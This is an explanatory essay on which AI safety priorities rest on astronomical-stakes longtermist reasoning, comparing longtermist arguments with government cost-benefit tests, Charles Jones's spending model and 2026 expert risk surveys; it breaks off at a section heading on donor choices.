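# Which AI Safety Priorities Depend on the Size of the Future, and Which Hold Up Without It

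## What is astronomical-stakes reasoning, and how can one tell whether a priority depends on it?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. The technical side includes alignment research, which tries to build systems that do what their developers and users intend, and security work, which protects powerful models from theft and misuse. The rest is governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements under which companies and states build the technology.

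Advocates of AI safety work give two reasons for it. An AI disaster could kill or subjugate people alive now. It could also end, or permanently spoil, a human future that might otherwise last millions of years and contain far more people than have ever lived. Both reasons often favour the same project, but someone moved only by the danger to the living may rank it lower, fund it less or run it differently than someone moved by the size of the future.

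Astronomical-stakes reasoning means arguing that an action matters most because of the vast number of future lives it might affect. It is the main support for strong longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines this as the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which begins roughly a century from now.

### The argument from the size of the future

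The modern form of the argument comes from Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many potential lives humanity loses for every second it delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. A larger estimate, which includes minds simulated on computers powered by the stars, is about 10^29 lives a second.

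Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these numbers alone would be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* uses that phrase only for the loss from delay, and uses "astronomical stakes" for the much larger loss if the future fails altogether.

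Two decades later the argument had a standard version. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set it out in five steps, whose premises they assume rather than defend:

1. Technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI create a worrying risk of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another irreversible outcome that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.
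2. Society could reduce that risk significantly, for example through technical AI safety research, pandemic preparedness and regulation.
3. The whole future of humanity is at stake, possibly millions or billions of years of it, so even a tiny reduction in the risk has enormous expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability).
4. Nearly all of that value lies more than a century away. A typical low-end estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10^16, or ten million billion.
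5. The far-future benefits of reducing the risk therefore exceed anything that a donor or government could achieve within the next hundred years.

The argument depends mostly on the multiplication in the third step. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction, times 10^16 lives, gives ten billion expected lives, more than the world's present population. One number in the fourth step looks like a mistake. Greaves and Tarsney put only 10^8 of the future lives in the next century, which is closer to the number of births in one year, whereas Greaves and MacAskill use 10^10 lives a century for an Earth of about today's population. Using 10^10 raises the next century's share of the total from one part in a hundred million to one part in a million, which is still easily small enough for the argument to hold.

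A figure of 10^16 is not high by the standards of this literature. Greaves and MacAskill tabulate scenarios that range from 10^14 lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate a probability-weighted average. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of that total is at least 10^24. Critics dispute both the population figures and the practice of multiplying them by very small probabilities.

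### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney argue that the five steps establish less than many longtermists believe. Their more modest conclusion, which they call minimal longtermism, is that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers have extremely important far-future reasons to move significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technology. It doesn't guide ordinary policy decisions, such as a transport minister's choice of bus routes. It could also be true even if, once the world spent 2% of global output on these risks, further money would be better spent on ordinary near-term causes.

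Expansive longtermism goes further in each of these respects. On this view, a very wide variety of actions could greatly improve the far future, effects on the far future settle nearly every choice that nearly everyone faces, and both claims would stay true for decades even if more than half of world output already went to improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether the view is correct, but they consider the arguments for it much more speculative. Apart from reducing technological risk, they find only a couple of actions with a fairly robust far-future case, chiefly investing money for philanthropists of later centuries to spend and hastening the settlement of space.

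Greaves and Tarsney illustrate how much the best budget for reducing existential risk depends on how much good the spending does. They assume that the world now spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on reducing this risk, and that returns are logarithmic both there and in ordinary consumption, so the value of an extra dollar halves each time spending doubles. The best level of spending is then a little under 0.25% of world output if an extra dollar spent on risk now does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe the ratio is 10 or less and others believe it is 10,000 or more. Two people who both accept strong longtermism can therefore favor budgets that differ by a factor of almost 300.

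A cruder form of the reasoning skips the calculations. Greaves and Tarsney call it the "appeal to astronomical stakes". It holds that the future is so large that almost any effect on the chance of existential catastrophe outweighs any near-term consideration. On this view, a nutritious breakfast makes a worker slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which slightly changes the long-run path of civilisation, and that slight change, multiplied by 10^30 lives, matters far more than the pleasure of the breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive. Nobody knows whether an extra dollar spent on existential risk does a hundred times or ten billion times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets, and the indirect effects of breakfast matter only if the true factor is near the top of that range.

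### Other standards for judging the same work

Bostrom's conclusion requires a way of valuing outcomes that adds people's welfare together, does not count a person for less because there are many others, does not discount heavily for time, and counts potential people. He was explicit that it does not require utilitarianism. Each rival standard lacks at least one of these four conditions.

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to compare a policy's costs with its benefits, both expressed in money. To express safety in money, officials use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000.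 Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life. A policy passes the test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, even if some people lose by it.

This method usually counts only a country's own citizens and discounts later benefits, so benefits in the year one million count for almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, regard that as an advantage in a democracy. They say the argument from the number of future lives "overshoots", because a government that followed it consistently would impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Most voters would not accept those costs, since they have limited concern for whether future generations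 exist. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the method already favours far more spending on catastrophic risks than governments now provide.

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* argues against such views but clearly illustrates their appeal. Suppose that $4,500 given to a malaria charity would save a child, who would live another 70 years. The same sum given to an organisation that works on nuclear risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10^-16), and survival would bring 10^17 further lives. In expectation, the malaria gift adds one life and the nuclear gift adds ten. Someone who holds a person-affecting view could reply that those ten lives belong to people who do not exist and need never exist. If the catastrophe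 would kill everyone, the nuclear gift saves, in expectation, less than one millionth of a life among the 8 billion people now living.

Some philosophers count only people who already exist, and others count everyone who will exist whatever we choose. In practice the two views nearly coincide, because almost any action soon changes which children people conceive, so hardly anyone in later generations would have existed regardless. *Astronomical Waste* makes this point in a footnote, and *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) spells it out. Unless qualified, "person-affecting view" will mean the version that counts only people who already exist.

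Concern for the next few generations is looser than either of these, with no official formula, and is probably closer to how most people think. It extends to children and grandchildren, including those not yet born, and fades about a century ahead.

A rights-based view is a moral view on which actions must be justifiable to each person affected, not only good in total. If a company exposes the public to a lethal risk for profit, it owes each exposed person a justification, and a large benefit to other people may not be one. Someone who is never born has no obvious complaint, so 10^16 possible lives carry little weight on this view. Greaves and MacAskill believe that their conclusion extends to any plausible moral theory, including theories that do not only maximise good outcomes. A defender of a strict rights-based view will disagree, because they refuse to add small claims together until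 they outweigh a large one.

None of these standards implies indifference to everyone born later. One can care about people born in 2150 without basing decisions on how many people might live by the year one million. A rights-based thinker can condemn burying leaking nuclear waste because it will poison whoever lives nearby in 2300, and the wrong is no greater because humanity may spread to other stars. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper observes that extinction is a smaller loss if one values improving people's lives but not creating new people with good lives. It adds that the case for strong longtermism may still hold, since there are ways to affect the far future besides preventing extinction. Denying that creating new people has value is therefore different from leaving out the far future, which means ignoring every effect on anyone, good or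 bad, beyond the next few generations.

### Four ways to depend on the far future

Work is stand-alone if the interests or rights of people alive now or in the next few generations are enough to justify it. It is far-future-dependent if its justification fails, or nearly fails, without far-future benefits. To sort an item, one removes those benefits from the case for it. This might change whether to do the work, how highly to rank it, how much to spend on it, or which way to act.

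The search for very large asteroids is a clear example of work that is worth doing only if far-future lives count. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates that finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across would cost at most $1.2 billion, and that the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. Even on the most generous assumptions, that any such impact would kill all 8 billion people and that detection would always prevent it, the search would save 53 lives in expectation, at more than $22 million each. When Greaves and MacAskill include 10^24 future lives, they estimate that every $100 would save 300,000 lives in expectation, even with much less generous assumptions about deflection.

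Setting aside the size of the future can change how priorities rank, even when the case for acting on them survives. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk over a century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, a ratio of 100 to 1. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war much higher, at about 5%, but expects humanity to eventually recover from most such wars. If we compare the risks by deaths among the living, and assume the two disasters would kill similar numbers, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

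Greaves and Tarsney's illustration applies to the question of how much to spend. The entire difference between 0.25% and 71% of world output came from the assumed value of an extra dollar, which depends heavily on how many future lives one counts.

The size of the future can also affect which policy someone favors, which is easier to overlook. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian has reasons for haste that a total utilitarian lacks. On the person-affecting view, if extinction only takes an average of 40 years from each living person, preventing it is very important, but roughly as important as fighting poverty and disease rather than more important than everything else. If fast technological progress might let some people alive today live vastly longer and better lives, the person-affecting utilitarian must also weigh the risk that people die of old age while they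 wait against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. The total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. The two could therefore disagree about whether to slow a technology down, even though both want to avoid extinction.

Work can therefore stand alone and yet owe its rank, its budget or its direction to the far future.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability that all 8 billion people die by p. How large must p be for the money to be well spent?

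The first case is the US government. Shulman and Thornley value each statistical life at $11.8 million, the Department of Transportation's figure for 2021, which puts the value of about 330 million American lives at about $3.9 quadrillion. Since $1 billion is roughly one four-millionth of that, the programme passes if p is at least 1 in 4 million. At that threshold, it saves about 85 American lives in expectation. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025, which would lower the threshold to about 1 in 4.7 million.

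A donor who can give anywhere in the world faces a harder test, because lives are much cheaper to save elsewhere. *Our Top Charities*, a list from the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives estimates of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for the money GiveWell directed between 2022 and 2024. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people, if the charities could absorb that much at that price. Matching that requires p to be 1 in 40,000, or a quarter of a basis point (a basis point is 1 in 10,000).

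| Standard | Lives at stake | Lives that $1 billion must save | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cost-benefit analysis | 330 million | 85 | 1 in 4 million |
| Donor who counts people alive now | 8 billion | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Donor who adds the next century's births | 18 billion | 200,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Donor who counts 10^16 future lives | 10^16 | 200,000 | 1 in 50 billion |

The third row adds the roughly ten billion people who would be born over the next hundred years and treats their never being born as a loss equal to a death, which goes beyond a person-affecting view. Even so, the threshold moves by a factor of only a little over two, compared with more than a million when 10^16 lives are counted. Concern for one's grandchildren therefore changes the result far less than concern for the size of the future.

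If p is 1 in a billion, the programme saves, in expectation, a third of one American life, or eight lives worldwide at $125 million each. It fails every test that leaves out the far future. Counting 10^16 future lives justifies the money, because the programme then saves ten million lives in expectation, at $100 each.

A programme in the range between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 40,000 is a good use of US public funds even if distant generations are ignored. For a donor who compares it with malaria nets, it is a poor choice unless the donor counts those generations, so its rank depends on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill published a figure in this range in 2021, when they assumed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut existential risk from AI by at least 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Taken at face value, that is almost 40 times what the American test requires, but it works out at $12,500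 for each living person saved, two and a half times the charity's cost. They called the estimate highly conservative and said that no hard quantitative evidence existed to guide it, so it cannot settle whether AI safety meets the donor's threshold.

The same thresholds determine how much to spend. The first billion dollars in a neglected field may greatly reduce risk, and each further billion will usually reduce it less. An official who applies the American test would stop when the next billion would reduce risk by less than 1 in 4 million, while a donor who counts 10^16 lives would continue until the reduction fell below 1 in 50 billion.

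The example leaves out discounting and the delay before benefits arrive. If the reduction in risk came only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year, the highest that Shulman and Thornley apply, would roughly halve its value and raise the government's threshold to about 1 in 2 million. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the donor's threshold from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 23,000, because the malaria charities mostly save small children, who have perhaps 70 years ahead of them on Thornley's figure, compared with Bostrom's average of 40 for everyone alive. Adjustments of this size can decide a close case, but they make no difference when the reduction in risk is 1 in a billion, which is far below both thresholds.

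### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The example concerns a disaster that kills everyone, but many of the outcomes people call existential catastrophes would leave survivors. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, distinguishes extinction from the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from unrecoverable dystopia, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition that equates the term with human extinction. These outcomes are grouped together because each destroys humanity's long-term potential. This raises an objection to defending the reduction of existential risk without appealing to the far future. Except in the case of extinction, the concept already presupposes concern for the far future, since a person without that concern has no reason to worry about long-term potential.

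The objection is right about some outcomes. Greaves and Tarsney note that if humanity lived happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never settled space, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, because it would have achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential. It is hard to name anyone alive today who would be worse off. The case for working to prevent that outcome depends, by definition, on the far future.

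Greaves and MacAskill describe a dystopia in which an authoritarian leader achieves world domination through superintelligent AI, puts down opposition with an AI police force and army, and hands control to an AI successor so that the regime outlasts him. The people living under him would lose their freedom, and some would lose their lives. Only the harm from the regime's permanence lies in the far future. The rest gives reason to act under any of the rival standards, although counting only deaths would miss most of it.

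A catastrophe could also be the worst in history without being existential. A global catastrophe kills a large share of the people alive, whether or not humanity later recovers, and Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. A single estimate of "existential risk from AI" is therefore unreliable for calculations about people now alive. It leaves out disasters that kill billions without causing extinction, and it includes futures in which humanity loses control and nobody dies. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 1 in 100,000 has this problem because it covers any AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they do not estimate how many of those catastrophes would kill the people now alive.

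## Does reducing AI catastrophe risk pass an ordinary government cost-benefit test?

In the worked example, a $1 billion programme passed the American government's test if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by 1 in 4 million. Two studies that leave out the far future have tried to assess whether real programmes achieve this. Shulman and Thornley price a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income the United States should spend on AI risk alone.

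### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley's package runs for ten years. Its biological part includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The nuclear part is mostly diplomacy and changes to how the US keeps its missiles on alert. For AI, the government would fund research on alignment, governance and interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The listed costs total $319.6 billion, and Shulman and Thornley use $400 billion as a ceiling.

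To show that the danger is large, they combine Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, there is about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

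None of those probabilities enters the cost-benefit calculation itself. It needs only the amount by which the package lowers the risk, which Shulman and Thornley assume is at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe of this size kills at least five people in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
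3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives ten years later, discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%. Americans already alive in 2025 would receive roughly 80% of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, so the package passes even if people born later are not counted. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better guess. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

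Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction in risk with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in the things we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but on the cautious inputs the package breaks even at 0.06 points, so it would fail the test if the true reduction were half what they assume.

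The federal government reversed its guidance on discount rates in 2025. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had adopted a default rate of 2% for analysing regulations (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to withdraw that guidance and restore the 2003 version. The 2003 version requires agencies to use both 3% and 7%, according to *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a note from OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations. For public spending, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored guidance from 1992, *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, which sets a base rate of 7% after inflation. OMB (2026) also publishes rates of 1.1% to 2.0% after inflation, based on the Treasury's borrowing costs, but these do not apply to regulations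 or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

So 7% is again the main rate for a package like this one. At 2%, the benefit would be $1.04 trillion instead of $646 billion. The difference is modest because the catastrophes in question are at most ten years away. The 1992 guidance also calls for a supplementary calculation that multiplies public spending by 1.25, because taxes distort the economy. That raises the package's cost to $500 billion, just below the $517 billion in benefits to Americans already alive. Using the Department of Transportation's 2025 figure of $14.2 million per life, however, would double the cautious estimate of the total benefit to about $1.3 trillion.

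### AI safety's $10 billion

Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, while almost $300 billion of the itemised cost is for biological risks. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing, so that spending needs a separate test.

The table gives the reduction in risk that would repay the spending. The middle column follows the cautious calculation above. The right-hand column values each life at $14.2 million and adds the 25% surcharge for the burden of taxes. Both columns apply a 7% annual discount rate over ten years and count only American lives.

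| Share of people the catastrophe would kill | Cut in risk needed, cautious inputs | Cut in risk needed, current US figures |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Five in nine | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Everyone | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 190,000 |

Ord's 10% over a century is about 1% a decade. If that were the chance of an AI disaster that kills 5 billion people, spending $10 billion would be worthwhile, on the cautious inputs, if it removed about 1/700 of the risk. That seems a modest requirement, given that the world spends less than $100 million a year in this field, by Shulman and Thornley's estimate. However, Ord was estimating existential risk, not the risk of a particular number of deaths.

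### How much a longtermist policy would add

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by strong longtermism, partly because both would start with the same projects. AI safety, pandemic detection and safer laboratories are among the best ways to reduce existential risk, and by their estimates they are also good ways to save American lives. The longtermist government would also fund refuges and a few other projects that do little for people alive today, shift some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, and pay for many measures too expensive to pass the ordinary test.

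They expect the extra spending to achieve little because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Paying scientists to do safer research would halve the first probability, and the observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point. Once a cost-conscious government has funded the best measures, each one that a longtermist government adds therefore reduces the risk by less.

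The example shows how returns can diminish, but not how fast, and some measures increase the returns to others. A test that detects dangerous behaviour in an AI model, for instance, is worth more if a regulator can act on the result. Shulman and Thornley also illustrate the agreement between the two policies with a graph, but they say the exact position of each measure is provisional. Nobody has the data to draw that graph accurately for AI.

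"Almost as much" also depends on how many future lives one counts. In the pathogen example, the last quarter of a percentage point of risk reduction is small compared with the three-quarters already gained, but a donor who counts 10^16 future lives would value it at 25 trillion lives. To that donor, a government that stopped at three-quarters would have left most worthwhile spending undone. The argument does support a political claim. While spending is so low, people who care about the far future and people who don't can agree on the next several projects. They would agree on more if countries shared the cost. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cautious American test, but it could pass for a coalition of countries that each paid part.

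### Jones's formula

Jones begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. In 2020 the US gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, a country's annual output) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might make sense. He admits that 4% may not have been the right amount, and uses the comparison mainly to motivate a model.

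In the model, a typical American splits an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. Extinction can strike once, at the end of a period of T years, with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Someone who survives enjoys the rest of their life, which has a value V, discounted by a factor β because it comes later. With u(c) for the satisfaction from consumption, the person maximises

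u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y.

At the best level of spending, a dollar does equal good in either use, so u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV. Now multiply both sides by x and divide by u′(c) · c. Writing s for the share of income spent on safety, and η for the percentage fall in risk produced by 1% more spending, one gets

s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) · c).

The three terms on the right are the effectiveness of spending (η), the risk that remains, and the value of the rest of one's life relative to present consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 the average American consumes in a year. If η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of the three terms is 1.8%, so the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is a little under 2%.

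The full version replaces that guess about η with an assumption about how risk responds to money. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, and the other main inputs from similar ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. These results exclude the value of future people. When Jones includes the value of a future population as large as the present one, optimal spending in the baseline case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

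In 33% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when even the first dollar does more good as consumption, which Jones approximates with the condition ξ × T × WTP < 1. Here ξ is the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and WTP is the most that people would pay to eliminate all of it, as a fraction of a year's GDP. At baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective. The zeros come from the many random draws in which the risk is small or spending barely reduces it.

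The factor T in that condition looks like a mistake, and it matters a great deal. Spending for ten years multiplies both the benefit and the cost by ten, but the model seems to include only the increase in benefit. At baseline, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and removing all of it is worth 60% of a year's GDP, so the return is about 30 cents on the dollar. Per person, that means spending about $85,000 to lower the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The headline result has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs more than one and a half years of GDP, but by Jones's own figures removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

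Putting costs and benefits in the same units means dividing the value of life in the model by T. Optimal spending then falls to zero in the baseline case and, by a rough estimate, in more than four-fifths of the simulations. The version with a future population still supports spending about 5% of GDP. Optimal spending is also above zero if the ten-year risk of extinction exceeds about 2.4%, and it is roughly 8% of GDP at a risk of 5%. Jones repeated the original results in slides from July 2025, and the abstract of the published chapter still includes the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios without any value on future generations. That conclusion does not seem to follow under the baseline assumptions.

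This doesn't defeat the case for the $10 billion. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package averages $1 billion a year for AI, and a government could reasonably refuse the larger sum and pay the smaller. But the case for the smaller sum also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. At Jones's baseline, the first $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 800,000, well short of the 1 in 190,000 in the table, so early spending must be at least four times as effective as he assumes to pass the test. In a field with so little funding, it could easily be a hundred times as effective. Neither study measures how effective it would be, and Jones ends his slides by asking what evidence there is.

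### Newer estimates of the risk

Both studies take their risk figures from the personal estimates of Ord and other individuals and from surveys of AI researchers. In the survey Jones cites, of more than 2,500 researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was either 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Shulman and Thornley note that answers to an earlier survey in the series changed implausibly with small changes of wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that attention to such speculative scenarios distracts from present harms, including discrimination and lost privacy. The survey's lead researcher replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

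A panel of AI experts gave newer figures in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, under two assumptions about progress. The medians were:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
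| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Only the rapid scenario reaches Ord's 10% within the century, and it does so for an event that may kill a tenth of humanity, which is much milder than the catastrophes in either study. AI safety spending still does reasonably well in the American test under these forecasts. If each such catastrophe killed one person in ten, the $10 billion would need to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 19,000. That is about 7% of the risk to 2030 in the slow scenario, and about 0.5% in the rapid one. These shares are somewhat too high, because the programme would also protect people after 2030. The spending is hard to justify on the slow scenario alone, but in the rapid scenario it would need to achieve very little.

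Jones's much larger budgets are harder to justify. In consistent units, they pass a cost-benefit test only if the ten-year extinction risk is above about 2.4%. The panel's median probability for a far less deadly event by 2030 is 1%, even if progress is rapid.

Two other surveys from 2026 got more alarming numbers by asking about smaller disasters. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of the national security professionals surveyed saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more by 2050. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts put at least a 10% chance on catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), that study counted as a catastrophe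 any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Neither result can be substituted for the probabilities that Shulman and Thornley or Jones use. If a disaster killed 10 million people worldwide, and Americans in proportion, the $10 billion would have to lower its probability by about 0.4 percentage points to pay for itself, which is far harder to meet than any threshold in the table.

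### Are these probabilities fit for policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such numbers at all. They argue that a probability can come from the frequency of similar events, a sound theory, or personal judgment. Human extinction through AI has no precedent, and no theory yields its probability, so only personal judgment is left. Some forecasters have excellent records, but on the kinds of questions that resolve often and soon. Nobody can check enough forecasts of unprecedented disasters to learn whether a person who says 1% is better informed than one who says 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

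Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that no scientific method can determine the odds of an AI catastrophe, and that some people who quote such odds mean extinction while others mean something less severe. Few people dispute these facts; the disagreement is over what a government should do about the risk.

Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. This is a good answer to someone who is unsure whether the risk is 3% or 10%. It is weaker against someone who thinks the risk might be 1 in 100,000, because no programme can cut a risk that small by 1 in 65,000. The threshold also applies to the risk removed, so the official needs a view on how well safety research works, and there are few surveys on that question.

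Federal practice gives Narayanan and Kapoor limited support. Under OMB's reinstated guidance, analysts should use objective probabilities "whenever possible", explain where their figures come from, and show how the result changes when the assumptions do. The guidance does not tell them to leave out a benefit because its probability is uncertain. An official who declines to estimate the risk still has to set a budget. A budget near zero makes sense only if further spending would achieve very little, so choosing one involves an unstated judgment about the same unknown quantities.

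Simulation can represent the uncertainty but cannot remove it. When Jones raised the highest risk in his draws from 2% to 10%, average optimal spending rose from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%. He chose both limits by judgment, and taking ten million draws does not make the results more reliable than those choices.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley can avoid the whole dispute, because their calculation doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. A pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 has happened about once a century, and one estimate puts Covid-19's cost to the US at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a repeat by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their biological measures cost.

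AI has no such record yet. The nearest substitute is a forecast of smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. They gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% within the decade. The government values preventing fifty American deaths at $710 million, so preventing an event that small would never repay $10 billion. Preventing a $100 billion event would, but only if the programme lowered its probability by ten percentage points, about a third of that 31%, before any discounting. Unless smaller harms turn out to be frequent, the ordinary case for AI safety spending has to include some chance of an unprecedented disaster.

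Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government policies that suit a wide range of views about the risk and would help even if the risk were negligible. Much of the $10 billion could meet that standard, since research on making AI systems reliable has other uses and a research grant restricts nobody's freedom. Their objection has more force against licensing rules or a halt to development. Those policies would also need a different cost-benefit analysis, because their largest cost might be the medicine and economic growth that people lose during the delay. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion doesn't include that cost, and Jones assumes that AI will be developed, having analysed whether to develop it in a separate 2024 paper.

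## Would AI safety still be a donor's best choice if only the next few generations counted?

A government can justify funding a safety programme by showing that its benefits exceed its costs. A donor usually wants to know whether the programme is the best use of the next dollar, which is harder to show. Many funders of AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. They compare the programme with the best charity that still needs money, not with an average regulation.

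People easily confuse the two standards. In 2025, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) drew the objection that it valued a life at $10 million when GiveWell's charities save one for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* replies that the two numbers are in different units. The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, while the $5,000 is a price, which matters to someone who has already decided to give the money away.

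### Malaria nets, hens and existential risk

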